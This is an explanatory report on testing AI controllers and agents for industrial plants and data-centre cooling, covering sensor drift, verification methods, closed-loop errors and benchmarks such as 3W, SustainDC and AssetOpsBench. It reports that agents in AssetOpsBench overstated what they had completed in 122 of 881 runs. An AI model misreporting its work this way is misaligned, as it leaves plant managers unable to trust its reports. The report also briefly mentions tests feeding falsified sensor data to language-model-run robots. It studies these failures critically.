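Random noise is the easiest sensor fault to test and usually the least dangerous. Averaging 100 independent readings cuts noise of 1 °C to 0.1 °C, but does not reduce a constant error of 2 °C.

A shift can also be just a change in how often familiar conditions occur. Suppose a model's average error is 0.3 °C at low server load and 0.9 °C at high load. If the hall spends 80% of its time at low load, the overall error is 0.42 °C. If the hall fills up and the proportions reverse, the error rises to 0.78 °C, although the model has seen every condition before. *Artificial Intelligence in Industry 4.0* (Windmann, Schieseck and colleagues, 2024), a review of industrial AI, lists wear and changes in operation among the causes of such shifts.

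Evidence on manipulation comes mostly from outside process plants. *RIPA* (2026) tested falsified sensor data on robots run by language models and found that a model's size did not predict its resistance.

### What statistical, formal and empirical methods can establish

ISO/IEC sorts the ways of testing neural networks into three families and expects engineers to combine them.

| Family | How it works | What a good result establishes | Where it stops scaling |
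|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measures performance on datasets with and without a disturbance | The failure rate is probably below a stated level for conditions like those in the data | Rare failures and combinations of many disturbances |
| Formal | Uses mathematics to check every input in a defined range | The property holds throughout that range | Large networks and wide ranges |
| Empirical | Uses field trials, experiments and expert judgement | The system behaved acceptably in the situations people observed | Dangerous or rare situations that nobody can safely stage |

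The number of possible combinations of disturbances quickly becomes too large for statistical testing to cover thoroughly. Ten disturbances at five levels each give almost ten million combinations, even before the tester varies their order or timing. Sampling can find counterexamples, but it may miss a small dangerous region because it tests so few of the combinations.

A formal method ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. One such method, abstract interpretation, passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose part of a network takes a number between −1 and 1 and subtracts it from itself. The answer is always zero. If the method tracks only the two ranges and does not record that they belong to the same number, it gives a range of −2 to 2. This range contains the true answer but is too wide to prove that the answer stays below 1. Such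 losses of precision build up from layer to layer.

An exact solver avoids the loss by considering cases. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 30 units can have over a billion on-off patterns. Solvers can rule out most patterns without checking them individually, but large networks remain difficult.

A simple limiter after the network keeps a setpoint between 18 and 27 °C, so engineers don't need a proof for that. A proof is more useful for a property that a limiter cannot easily enforce, such as that a warmer intake reading never leads to a warmer setpoint when all other readings stay the same. Even then, the proof covers only the network, so the hall can still overheat if the network responds correctly to a false reading.

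The first two parts of the series are published. Voting on the third, which covers statistical methods, had closed by mid-2026, but ISO/IEC still listed it as a draft. The draft requires developers to set and justify thresholds before the assessment, which prevents them from choosing a pass mark that their model has already met. It also requires them to test disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations.

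### Why a good predictor can be a bad controller

When a model is tested on recorded data, its predictions don't affect later readings. Whatever it predicts for 10:00, the next test uses the reading recorded at 10:05. Once the model controls the plant, its output at 10:00 changes the next reading and everything after it. ISO/IEC uses the term reachability for whether a system in such a loop can enter a set of unwanted states.

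Small prediction errors can accumulate when a controller feeds each prediction into the next. Suppose a model underestimates the next temperature by 0.1 °C at every step, and 90% of any earlier error carries over. In a test on recorded data, each prediction starts from a measured temperature, so the error stays at 0.1 °C. If the controller plans an hour ahead in five-minute steps, the final prediction is about 0.7 °C too low.

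A controller that searches for the best action tends to choose one whose result its model predicts too favorably. If 1,000 actions would all produce the same temperature, and the model's prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the action with the lowest predicted temperature will on average be about 1.6 °C warmer than predicted. The effect is usually smaller in practice because similar actions tend to have similar errors, but a test of average error on past actions doesn't measure it.

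The new controller may also bring the plant into operating conditions that the old one never reached. ISO/IEC cautions that a statistical test can miss the sequences that lead to an unwanted state, and recommends such tests only where the range of possible outputs is small enough for good coverage.

#### A sensor that drifts by two degrees

A small example shows how an error travels around the loop. Suppose a hall follows this rule every five minutes:

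next room temperature = 0.6 × present temperature + 0.4 × (setpoint + 6)

The room therefore settles 6 °C above the supply-air setpoint. The AI uses this exact rule to pick the setpoint that should bring the room sensor to 25 °C. After each step, it corrects all later predictions by adding half the difference between the reading and its prediction. With a working sensor, the setpoint is 19 °C and the room stays at 25 °C.

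Now the sensor reads 2 °C too low. In the table the whole error appears at once, so that each step is visible.

| Decision | Reading before | Setpoint | Predicted next reading | Actual next reading | True room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 25.0 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| First after the fault | 23.0 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| Second | 24.2 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 26.6 |
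| Third | 24.6 | 21.1 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 26.8 |
| Eventually | 25.0 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 27.0 |

The first false reading makes the room look too cold, so the controller raises the setpoint by 3 °C. The next reading is 0.8 °C below the prediction. This difference is a clue that something is wrong, but the learning step treats it as a change in the plant and corrects for it. Eventually the predictions match the false readings exactly, and the screen shows 25 °C while the room is at 27 °C, which leaves no margin if the limit is 27 °C.

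Without the learning step, the room would have settled at 26.2 °C and the 0.8 °C discrepancy would have remained visible. Adaptation can therefore make this fault harder to detect. If the sensor drifted over 200 days, the discrepancy with the learning step would stay below a thousandth of a degree.

A test on recorded data would have missed most of this. With the room at 25 °C and the old setpoint of 19 °C, the faulty reading makes the model predict 23.8 °C, which is 1.2 °C too low. A tester who allowed errors up to 1.5 °C would pass the model.

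A two-degree error is also difficult to detect. The model in *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) reliably identified a degraded sensor only when its noise exceeded ±2.0 °C. A steady offset may be easier or harder to detect than noise, depending on what else the model can compare it with.

Some protections against faulty sensor readings are not designed for slow drift. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a learned controller for building cooling whose forecaster has a proven limit on the influence of any single corrupt reading. The forecaster uses three days of readings at five-minute intervals, or 864 per sensor. When a sensor drifts slowly, all 864 are slightly wrong and none stands out. Comparing sensors can reveal the drift, but *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* notes that this requires the plant to have redundant sensors.

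### From recorded data to live control

A sensible test sequence starts where failures do little harm and gradually becomes more realistic. The table lists suggested faults for testing a cooling controller at each step, along with results that should stop its release.

| Step | Faults to inject | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Missing, frozen, late and drifting readings, and swapped labels | Excessive error in any important condition, or a predicted effect in the wrong direction |
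| Simulator | The same faults with the AI in control, plus failed fans, failed chillers and sudden changes in load | A temperature over the limit, or setpoints that keep swinging |
| Hardware in the loop | Lost messages, restarts, stuck valves and slow networks | A late switch to the fallback, or a response that the simulation did not predict |
| Shadow operation | Faults in a copy of the live readings | Unsafe proposals, or a fault that the monitor misses |
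| Limited live control | Small, reversible faults, such as disconnecting the AI or a spare sensor | Any breach of a limit, or an operator takeover that nobody can explain |

Testers can use recorded data to simulate thousands of sensor faults quickly. They can also keep unusual weeks out of the training data and then test the model on them. But these tests cannot establish that the controller is safe, for the reasons given in the worked example.

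The simulator is the first step that tests the system in closed loop, and it is the best place to test combinations of faults. Twelve kinds of fault make 66 pairs. By the rule of three, 60 runs of a pair without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 5% of such runs fail. Testing every pair this way takes 3,960 runs, or less than three days at one minute of computing per run. The result applies only to the range of loads, weather and timings in the runs, and only as far as the simulator resembles the plant.

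*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller trained on a poor approximation of a laboratory system. It seemed successful in simulation but was brittle on the real equipment. The researchers traced much of the difference to damping, the tendency of motion to die away, which the approximation had left out. A controller trained on a more accurate model worked on the equipment without further tuning.

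Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real control equipment to a simulated process or a small physical one. It can reveal delays and faults in communication that a pure simulation leaves out. How controllers rank can also depend on the disturbance, which a single robustness score would hide. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) reports tests with the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft, in which a learned controller and two other types ranked in a different order under sensor noise than under unmodelled dynamics.

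Moving a model onto plant hardware can change the model. Engineers sometimes reduce the precision of its arithmetic to make it run faster, and ISO/IEC recommends checking afterwards that the earlier thresholds still hold.

Shadow operation uses live data, but the loop is open again, as in the first phase of the North Sea pilot. Because the AI's proposals are not carried out, a month without a bad one is poor evidence of how the AI handles the consequences of its own actions. This step therefore cannot replace the two before it.

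*LC-Opt* proposes nearly the same sequence for liquid cooling, from its simulator to a small physical testbed, then shadow mode, then supervised control of non-critical equipment. When the paper appeared in late 2025, the testbed was still the next planned phase.

During limited live control, fallback takeovers are useful evidence even if nothing overheats. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, BCOOLER returned control to the existing rules whenever it found no safe action. If this happened much more often in a live trial than in simulation, the operator would have reason to stop the trial and find out why.

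### Causal inputs and prediction after a change

Giving a model only inputs that affect what it predicts can make it more robust. *Combining Causal Discovery and Machine Learning for Modeling Data Center Operations* (Zapata, Meyer and Müller, 2024) compares this approach with conventional ways of choosing inputs.

The researchers simulated two years in a 232-square-metre data-centre zone, hour by hour, and repeated this 100 times with different weather and computing loads. They changed the cooling setpoint abruptly about eight times per simulated year. They trained the models on the first year and used them to predict the second. The 99 possible inputs were 11 variables, each taken at nine earlier hours.

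Their algorithm first assumed that all the variables might be linked. It then removed the link between two variables if they were no longer related after it accounted for others. ABB's Granger tests, by contrast, examined one cooling unit and one cabinet at a time. The algorithm made obvious mistakes, such as finding that outdoor humidity affected the hour of the day, so the researchers added and removed links by hand.

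The next table gives the lowest average error in room temperature for each way of choosing inputs.

| Inputs | Number | Error over the year | Error in the five hours after a setpoint change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causally linked variables at specific hours | 6 | 0.21 °C | 0.43 °C |
| Causally linked variables at all nine hours | 54 | 0.22 °C | 0.52 °C |
| Conventional elimination of weak inputs | 49 | 0.22 °C | 0.52 °C |
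| Conventional ranking by decision trees | 6 | 0.24 °C | 0.54 °C |
| Everything | 99 | 0.22 °C | 0.52 °C |

The choice of inputs hardly mattered over the whole year. After a setpoint change, however, the six causal inputs reduced the error by about 17% compared with the best conventional method, and they gave the best model in 80 of the 100 simulations. The small number of inputs doesn't explain this improvement, because the six chosen by decision trees did worse than using all the inputs. Finding the right variables wasn't enough either, because including them at all nine hours removed the advantage.

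The experiment supports testing models separately after interventions, because most of the difference didn't show in the yearly average. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions, because the models were trained on a year that also contained about eight setpoint changes. The researchers' corrections also gave the method human knowledge that the conventional methods didn't get. The researchers measured only prediction, and an improvement of 0.09 °C is small compared with a sensor error of 2 °C.

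*Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) provides a good example of how to specify a sensor test. It examined a simple law for controlling fluid flow around a cylinder using one measurement of lift. The researchers added random noise equal to roughly 12%, 29% and 59% of the signal's natural variation. They left the law unchanged, used the same eight starting conditions at each noise level, and scored the true lift and drag instead of the noisy readings. The law remained beneficial at every level.

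Scoring true values matters because a controller can make a faulty sensor's readings look perfect, as in the drifting-sensor example. The control law kept working at every noise level tested, so its limit lies somewhere above 59%. The test used only random noise, so it provides little evidence about drift.

### Language-model agents in a simulated chemical plant

A language-model agent that runs a plant can also fail by choosing a plausible remedy that makes the fault worse. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested this in a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone. The plant has eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms, five pumps with standbys and 11 independent safety functions.

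The researchers injected ten single faults and ten combinations of faults, including five cases in which a pressure sensor read too low. Agents could change setpoints, reduce production or start a standby pump, but couldn't bypass the safety functions. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 cases.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared several checks on the agents' commands. In one, the language model reviewed its own proposal in a second call. Another simulated the next 30 minutes. A third used fixed rules that required the agent to cite trusted readings, name the hazard and follow procedures. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 cases.

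| Model | No extra check | Second call to the model | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

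All the agents did better than no agent. That is a weak baseline, however, because a fixed rule that starts the standby when a pump fails could probably have prevented some of the same stops. A fairer comparison would include such rules, much as *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) compares language models with PID control on a two-heater setup with faults.

Each combination ran only once, so differences of one or two stops could be chance. The clearest improvement was for Llama, the smallest model, with fixed rules. The rules seem to have helped partly by getting it to act. When a single pump failed, the unchecked version gave no command, while the version with rules started the standby within two and a half minutes. The rules came with different prompts and planning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of those changes.

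In one simulation, the tank that collects condensed liquid from the distillation column was leaking, and an unchecked agent lowered the tank's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes without an agent. Extra information about the process did not reliably prevent such mistakes, and a larger model, GPT-5 mini, made a similar one in several trials.

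The pressure-sensor results are more encouraging. In a separate test, the monitoring software detected a false pressure reading within a minute because the reading was no longer consistent with the plant's other measurements. A drift over several months would probably be harder to detect.

The largest gap is that the simulation paused while the agents chose a command. In one case, the main pump returning liquid to the column fails and the plant stops 6.9 minutes later. If detection takes two minutes, as it did in the separate test, less than five minutes remain to respond. Four of the configurations in the table took longer than that for an average decision, up to 405 seconds, so they might have reached the right command only after the plant had stopped.

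The simulation check also used an exact copy of the plant, including its true condition, and no real plant has such a copy. The study is therefore stronger evidence that agents can worsen faults than that any of these checks would make the agents safe.

### Who chooses the disturbances?

All of these tests depend on a list of faults. A supplier may choose faults that its product handles well, and even an impartial tester can inject only faults that people have thought of. A controller can pass every test and still fail in its first winter because ice blocks an air intake, a fault that was not on the list.

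No list of test faults can be complete, but choosing the faults better can reduce the problem. A plant owner can ask someone other than the supplier to select the faults and keep some secret until the test. ISO/IEC describes deriving disturbances from the intended conditions of use and collecting them from failures in the field. Random combinations may also expose problems that no engineer would have listed.

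The usual reply is to keep testing in service. The ISO/IEC draft requires operators to collect data regularly and check the system against its original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If the system keeps learning, they have to test each updated version on both old and new data. This can show that an update has made the model worse in summer conditions, but some old plant data, such as readings from before a technician cleaned a chiller, no longer apply.

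Monitoring for drift works best with something independent of the controller. Suppose staff compare a sensor with a trusted reference each day, and the difference normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. They can keep a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's difference − 0.1)

The subtraction stops ordinary variation from building up. If the sensor drifts by 0.01 °C a day and the alarm is set at a total of 1.0, the alarm will sound after about 24 days, when the sensor is only 0.24 °C wrong. A healthy sensor would cause a false alarm about once in two and a half years. In a hall with 100 sensors, that is still a false alarm about every nine days, and staff may start ignoring the alarms.

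Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, notes that detecting an unfamiliar input does little to predict how the system will perform on it. An unusual but harmless day could trigger an alarm, while the drifting sensor in the worked example could go undetected because its readings are entirely familiar. Operators therefore need to monitor outcomes as well as inputs, for example by using the servers' own temperature readings. Lohn accepts that detection is directly useful when the system has a safe mode to switch to, which is one reason to test the detector and the fallback together.

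This reply is convincing for slow changes, which leave time to retrain the model or recalibrate a sensor. It is much weaker for a fault that can overheat a hall in five minutes or start a kick, because monitoring may not reveal the missing test until the accident begins. The plant still depends on its independent protection system for those faults.

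## What benchmarks can and cannot show

When a supplier tests its own product in private, it chooses the faults, the data and the scoring method. A benchmark replaces those choices with a shared task and scoring method, so engineers can compare products and an independent party can repeat the test.

Reported savings in data-centre cooling need more checking. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* found that 18 of the 28 control studies in its sample used only simulation. It suggests re-running their headline results on shared simulators released in 2024 and 2025, as the cheapest way to check whether the savings hold up under the same conditions.

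A public benchmark isn't necessarily an independent check. If anyone can download the test answers, a supplier can try fifty versions of its model and publish only the best score. The check is much stronger when someone other than the supplier holds back the test cases or runs the final test.

Benchmarks for industrial plants are either datasets or simulators. A dataset contains recordings with known answers, which suits models that predict or detect faults. Testing a controller requires a simulator, because a recording can't show how the plant would respond to a new setpoint.

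### The Tennessee Eastman process

Chemical engineers have used a common test problem since 1993, when James Downs and Ernest Vogel of the Eastman Chemical Company published a simulation based on a real process, with the chemistry disguised. In the simulated plant, which has a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper, gases react to form two liquid products. The simulation has 41 measurements, 12 adjustable controls and 20 preset disturbances, such as the loss of a feed or a sticking valve.

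A controller has to maintain production and the product mix through these disturbances while staying within shutdown limits. If the reactor pressure passes 3,000 kilopascals, for example, the plant shuts down and the run ends.

Researchers also use recordings from the simulator as a dataset for fault detection. In a common version, each test recording lasts 48 hours, with a reading every three minutes and a fault that starts after eight hours. Researchers usually score a detector by the share of readings it flags after the fault starts and by its rate of false alarms before then.

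Three of the disturbances hardly affect the measurements, and standard statistical methods from around the year 2000 missed nearly all of the faulty readings from them. Many papers leave these three out, which makes averages hard to compare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of faulty readings for 17 disturbances and 5% for the other three. Its average is 81.5% over all 20 but 95% without those three. A buyer who sees only the average can't tell which disturbances it covers.

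### Petrobras's 3W dataset

The Brazilian oil company Petrobras released the 3W dataset in 2019 because public recordings of trouble in oil wells were scarce. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which contains 2,228 recordings that experts labelled as normal or as one of nine types of event. The real recordings come from 42 offshore wells between 2011 and 2023.

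| Type of recording | Real | Simulated | Hand-drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 594 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden rise in water and sediment | 4 | 114 | 10 |
| Unexpected closure of the downhole safety valve | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| Severe slugging (regular surges in flow) | 32 | 74 | 0 |
| Unstable flow | 343 | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid loss of productivity | 11 | 439 | 0 |
| Quick restriction in the production choke (the valve that regulates flow) | 6 | 215 | 0 |
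| Mineral scale in the production choke | 36 | 0 | 10 |
| Hydrate (an ice-like solid) in the production line | 14 | 81 | 0 |
| Hydrate in the service line | 57 | 150 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,119** | **1,089** | **20** |

These wells were producing oil, so 3W contains no kicks and cannot test a drilling crew's kick detector. It is realistic in other ways, because the researchers left the real data's gaps and stuck sensors in place. Each recording has room for 27 variables. Across the dataset, about 66% of the variables are missing and 10% are frozen, although roughly half of the gaps exist only because the simulated and hand-drawn recordings lack the 20 variables that version 2 added.

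Some events have too few real recordings to support much of a claim. A detector that catches all four real cases of a sudden rise in water could still miss about half of such events, at 95% confidence. *Unlocking Data-driven Solutions for Oil Wells Monitoring*, a post about the project, argues that operators could get more examples of rare events by pooling their labelled data. That seems right, and a private test can't offer such pooling.

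Simulated recordings fill the gaps in the table, but they all come from one model of one well. They contain no noise, and the simulation represents a growing hydrate plug as a valve that closes at a steady rate.

Mixing real, simulated and hand-drawn recordings also creates a shortcut for models. Every normal recording is real, and every simulated or hand-drawn recording contains an event. A model could label anything that looks artificial as an event, and it would catch 68% of the events in the dataset with no false alarms, without learning anything about oil wells. Testing only on real recordings avoids this but leaves few cases of the rarest events.

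Vargas and colleagues also say that nobody verified which plant tag each real variable came from or what its original unit was. If tags were swapped in the benchmark, a model trained on it could therefore learn the same mistake it would make in a plant.

*An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (Lopes, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose language model, Qwen3.5, on 3W. The model received summary statistics from four sensors and ranked the nine types of event by likelihood. It ranked the correct type first in 35% of 191 segments and in the top three in 64%, compared with 11% and 33% for random guessing.

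The average hides large differences between events. The model put the right answer first for 86% of safety-valve closures but for only one of 14 service-line hydrates. Lopes and colleagues note that unstable flow and rapid loss of productivity can result from several of the other events, so some of the errors reflect overlapping categories. They also intend the model to explain and check a specialised classifier's output, so 35% is not the best that software can do on 3W.

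3W has only six real recordings of a quick choke restriction, but this test used 15 segments of that type. The segments must include simulated data or several pieces of the same recording, and both are less informative than 15 separate events.

### A score that fell from 0.98 to 0.74

Fault-detection studies often report an F1 score, which combines two quantities:

precision = true alarms ÷ all alarms

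recall = events detected ÷ all events

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector that never raises a false alarm but misses 90% of events has an F1 of 0.18.

In *Prediction of Thermal Hazards in a Real Datacenter Room*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili, Zanghieri and colleagues (2021) studied a room with 3,312 computers at CINECA, an Italian supercomputing centre. Their neural network used six hours of temperatures to predict whether the next six hours would count as a "thermal hazard". They tested it in two ways and compared it with a trivial method that assumes the present state will continue.

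| Method and test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change, over 2019 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Neural network, tested on a random 20% of 2019 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Neural network, trained on May and tested on the first week of June | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The random test was too easy because, as with the temperature readings discussed earlier, a random split leaves near-copies of the test samples in the training set. If the six-hour samples start ten minutes apart, two neighbours share 97% of their readings and nearly always have the same label. If 80% of the samples are then randomly assigned to the training set, there is a 96% chance that it contains at least one of a test sample's two neighbours. The network can therefore do well by matching test samples to near-copies from its training set.

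This overlap is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test reaches the model during training. Because the split was random, the network also learned from days that came after the ones it was predicting, which is impossible in a working plant.

Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The training data also shrank from about 290 days' worth to 31, and conditions in June may have differed from those in May. A cleaner experiment would keep the amount of training data the same and change only the split. It would also score the trivial method on the same week in June, since that method's 0.72 covers the whole year.

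The definition of a hazard also matters here. CINECA's staff reported two thermal hazards in 2019, but the researchers' labels put the room in hazard 19.5% of the time. The researchers counted a computer as hot when its intake air was above its own 95th percentile for the year, and a six-hour period as a hazard when at least 5% of its readings were hot. By definition, about 5% of the year's readings are hot, so a period only had to reach the yearly average. If the threshold had been 15% of readings, hazards would have covered 3.8% of the year and still included both reported incidents. The researchers deliberately chose the more sensitive threshold, but a high F1 score on these labels is little evidence that a model can predict a dangerous failure.

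#### Choosing the best of many models

A follow-up, *HazardNet* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2024), raised the time-ordered score to 0.87, mainly by giving the network the temperature and position of every computer in the room. The improvement may be real, but the paper lists 13 versions of the network with scores from 0.73 to 0.87, all for the same week in June. A week contains only 28 six-hour periods that don't overlap.

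Picking the highest-scoring of many versions tends to select one whose score was raised by chance. Suppose 13 versions are all equally good, with a true score of 0.80, and chance shifts each measured score by a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 13 will score about 0.88 on average. When the versions are tested on the same week of data, they share some of the chance error, which makes the effect smaller, but a best score of 0.87 still needs confirming on a week not used to choose the version.

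The researchers defend the random split because it tests a model across the whole year. That is a fair objection to relying on one week in June. Holding back whole weeks would give the same coverage with much less leakage, provided the weeks came from every season and the researchers discarded samples that straddle a boundary. To predict a plant's future behaviour, all the training data should also predate the test data.

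The same problem can arise with 3W, which has an average of 27 real recordings per well. A model trained and tested on the same wells may learn their peculiarities, so the test should use wells that are entirely absent from the training data.

### False alarms when events are rare

False alarms can outnumber true ones when events are rare, as with the kick detector on thirty rigs. A test hides this if events are more common in it than in the plant, even if the test data are perfectly separated from the training data. The next table uses invented numbers for a detector that catches 95% of events and raises a false alarm in 5% of the periods without an event.

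| | Balanced test | Working plant |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with an event | 1,000 | 100 |
| Periods without an event | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Events detected | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 50 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The detector is the same in both columns, but in the plant 98% of its alarms are false. If each period lasts six hours, the plant has one or two events and about 73 false alarms a year. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%.

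Of the real recordings in 3W, 47% contain an event. That is useful for training, but events are rarer in a working well, so precision measured on 3W won't match precision in operation.

Lopes and colleagues' results show the same dependence in a second test, where their language model judged whether another classifier's answers were valid. Of the answers the model accepted, 91% were right, but accepting all 187 answers would have given 80%, because 149 of them were right. If half of the answers had been wrong and the model had accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates, 72% of the accepted answers would have been right.

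A more useful benchmark report would give recall for each type of event and the number of false alarms per day of normal operation. Plant engineers could then combine those figures with their own estimates of how often events happen.

### SustainDC and BOPTEST

Simulators avoid some of these problems because they can generate new test conditions, but their scores depend on what their designers chose to model. For example, *SustainDC* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, combines three tasks: scheduling computing jobs that can wait, setting the temperature of the cooling air, and charging or discharging a battery. A run covers 31 days in 15-minute steps. At each step the cooling controller can lower, keep or raise its setpoint, within a range of 16–23 °C.

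The benchmark measures carbon emissions, cooling energy, server energy, water use and the backlog of delayed jobs. In the published results, a learned cooling controller did better overall than the conventional rules in ASHRAE's Guideline 36. The ranking of the learning methods varied by location. HASAC came first in Arizona but not everywhere else, and Naug and colleagues don't fully understand why. A supplier that reported only the Arizona results could give a misleading picture.

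The main charts are also hard to interpret because they show each method relative to the average of the others. A large gap on a chart might represent a small saving in electricity, and adding a poor competitor would make every other method look better.

None of the five scores counts overheating. By default, the cooling controller is rewarded only for using less energy. The 23 °C cap limits the risk, but the air entering a rack can be warmer than the air leaving the cooling unit. If it were 6 °C warmer than the cap, it would reach 29 °C, which is above ASHRAE's recommended range, without affecting any safety score.

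The simulator also leaves out much of what makes cooling failures dangerous. It calculates each intake temperature by adding a fixed offset to the current supply temperature, so it doesn't model the gradual warming after a fan stops. It sizes the cooling equipment to suit the servers, and it simplifies the pumps and cooling towers so that the simulation runs faster. These choices are reasonable for comparing energy use over a month, but they make SustainDC unsuitable for showing that a controller copes with a failed chiller.

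The computing load may also change too gradually. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* recommends testing existing controllers with measured power profiles from AI chips, because training runs can change the load abruptly. *DCcluster-Opt* (Guillen-Perez, Naug and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark by several of the same researchers, covers how to distribute work among data centres in different places, which is a different task from keeping one hall safe.

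BOPTEST, the Building Optimization Testing Framework, dates from 2021 and covers heating, cooling and ventilation in buildings. *Evaluation methodology of Model Predictive Controllers for building's energy systems* (2025) describes its three parts: a standard set of simulated buildings, software that connects a controller to them, and common calculations of performance. The performance measures include energy, cost, emissions and discomfort. Each result is for a particular building and test period, so a claim to be "best on BOPTEST" means little unless both are specified.

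*Bayesian Optimization with Structured Measurements* (2026) tunes a controller for one zone of a commercial building. Radiators connected to a district heating network warm the zone, and the controller acts every 15 minutes. The building is simulated, although the paper calls this a "real-world building control task". The controller gets the outdoor temperature and sunlight directly from the simulator, whereas a real one would depend on sensors and weather forecasts that can be wrong.

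BOPTEST measures thermal discomfort in kelvin-hours, the number of degrees outside the comfort range multiplied by the time spent there. One kelvin-hour could be 0.1 °C too warm for ten hours, or 10 °C too warm for six minutes. This is a sensible way to add up discomfort for office workers, but for servers the first case is trivial and the second could cause a shutdown.

Combining such a measure with energy savings in a single score makes the problem worse. Suppose a benchmark awards one point for each percent of energy saved and subtracts one for each degree-hour above 27 °C. Controller A saves 10% but lets the hall stay at 33 °C for ten minutes, so it loses one point and scores nine. Controller B never exceeds the limit but ranks lower, with eight points, because it saves only 8%.

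Raising the penalty would reverse this result, but a large enough saving could still outweigh another violation. It would be better to treat the temperature limit as a pass mark and rank only the controllers that meet it, much as the Tennessee Eastman plant shuts down at its pressure limit. The report should also give the worst temperature and the longest violation, since an average can hide both.

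### A benchmark for maintenance agents

Language-model agents need a different kind of test because they combine many steps, such as finding the right sensor, analysing its history and drafting a work order. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 141 such tasks involving four data-centre chillers and two air handling units. The agents have access to 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 maintenance records.

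Some benchmark tasks test whether an agent recognises that it can't answer. In one, the agent has to forecast a chiller's energy use for a week in April 2020. The power readings are all zero because the chiller was off, so to pass, the agent must report that the data are insufficient rather than produce a plausible forecast.

The best completion rate in the main comparison was 65%, by GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Current models would probably do better. The rate also depended heavily on how the software organised the work, and fell to 38% when GPT-4.1 had to plan all its steps in advance. The score therefore measures the model and its surrounding software together, so a supplier that changes the software can't keep quoting the old score.

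Industrial users also need consistency. If an agent had an independent 65% chance of success on each attempt, it would succeed five times in a row only 12% of the time. In practice, an agent may repeatedly pass some tasks and repeatedly fail others, so the benchmark would have to run each task several times to measure consistency.

Another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, graded the answers. Patel and colleagues chose it because it agreed more closely with human experts than GPT-4.1 did in a check on 40 tasks. But Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the models being tested, so some of the answers it graded were its own. Grades from a model that wasn't being tested would be more convincing.

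Agents sometimes overstated what they had completed, with 122 such cases in the 881 runs analysed. This is the most worrying finding for a plant, because a maintenance manager could deal with an agent that admits it failed to create a work order, but might not discover the failure if the agent reports success.

More than 250 people later entered a public competition on the benchmark. The competition used hidden tasks, which made it harder to tune an agent to the answers. Results on other equipment varied widely. Agents completed nearly all of a set of tasks based on industrial work orders, but only 27% of 15 tasks about compressors on metro trains. Success with chillers is therefore weak evidence about pumps on a drilling rig. The tasks concern maintenance and analysis, so they don't test whether an agent can safely control the equipment.

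### Using a benchmark result in an assurance case

An assurance case needs a specific claim, and benchmarks support some claims much better than others.

| Claim | What a benchmark result can contribute |
|---|---|
| The method can do this type of task | Good evidence, if the test data were separate from training |
| Product A performs better than product B | Good evidence for the benchmark's conditions and scores |
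| An update has not made the model worse | Useful evidence, if the plant also repeats its own tests |
| The model will work at this plant | Partial evidence, to the extent that the conditions match |
| Dangerous failures are rare enough | Little evidence, unless the test is large and has a realistic mix of conditions |
| The fallback will take over in time | None, unless the test includes the fallback |

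The fourth claim needs an extra argument that the benchmark resembles the plant. For a cooling controller, engineers could list the plant's range of loads, weather, setpoints and equipment faults and mark which of them the simulator covers. SustainDC, for example, covers supply air only up to 23 °C and includes no test of a failed chiller. Engineers at a plant that runs its supply air at up to 25 °C would have to cover both gaps with their own robustness tests.

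Poor results are often more informative than good ones, especially when the test is easy. If a controller breaks a temperature limit in a simulator with perfect sensors and no equipment faults, the supplier has to explain why it would do better in a real hall. The explanation might be sound, for instance if the simulator's physics are wrong.

A result should come with enough detail for a sceptic to repeat it, including the versions of the benchmark and the model, how the researchers separated training data from test data, how many model variants they tried, and the results for each type of event. Vargas and colleagues warn that differences between versions of 3W can make scores hard to compare, so a result should state which version it used.

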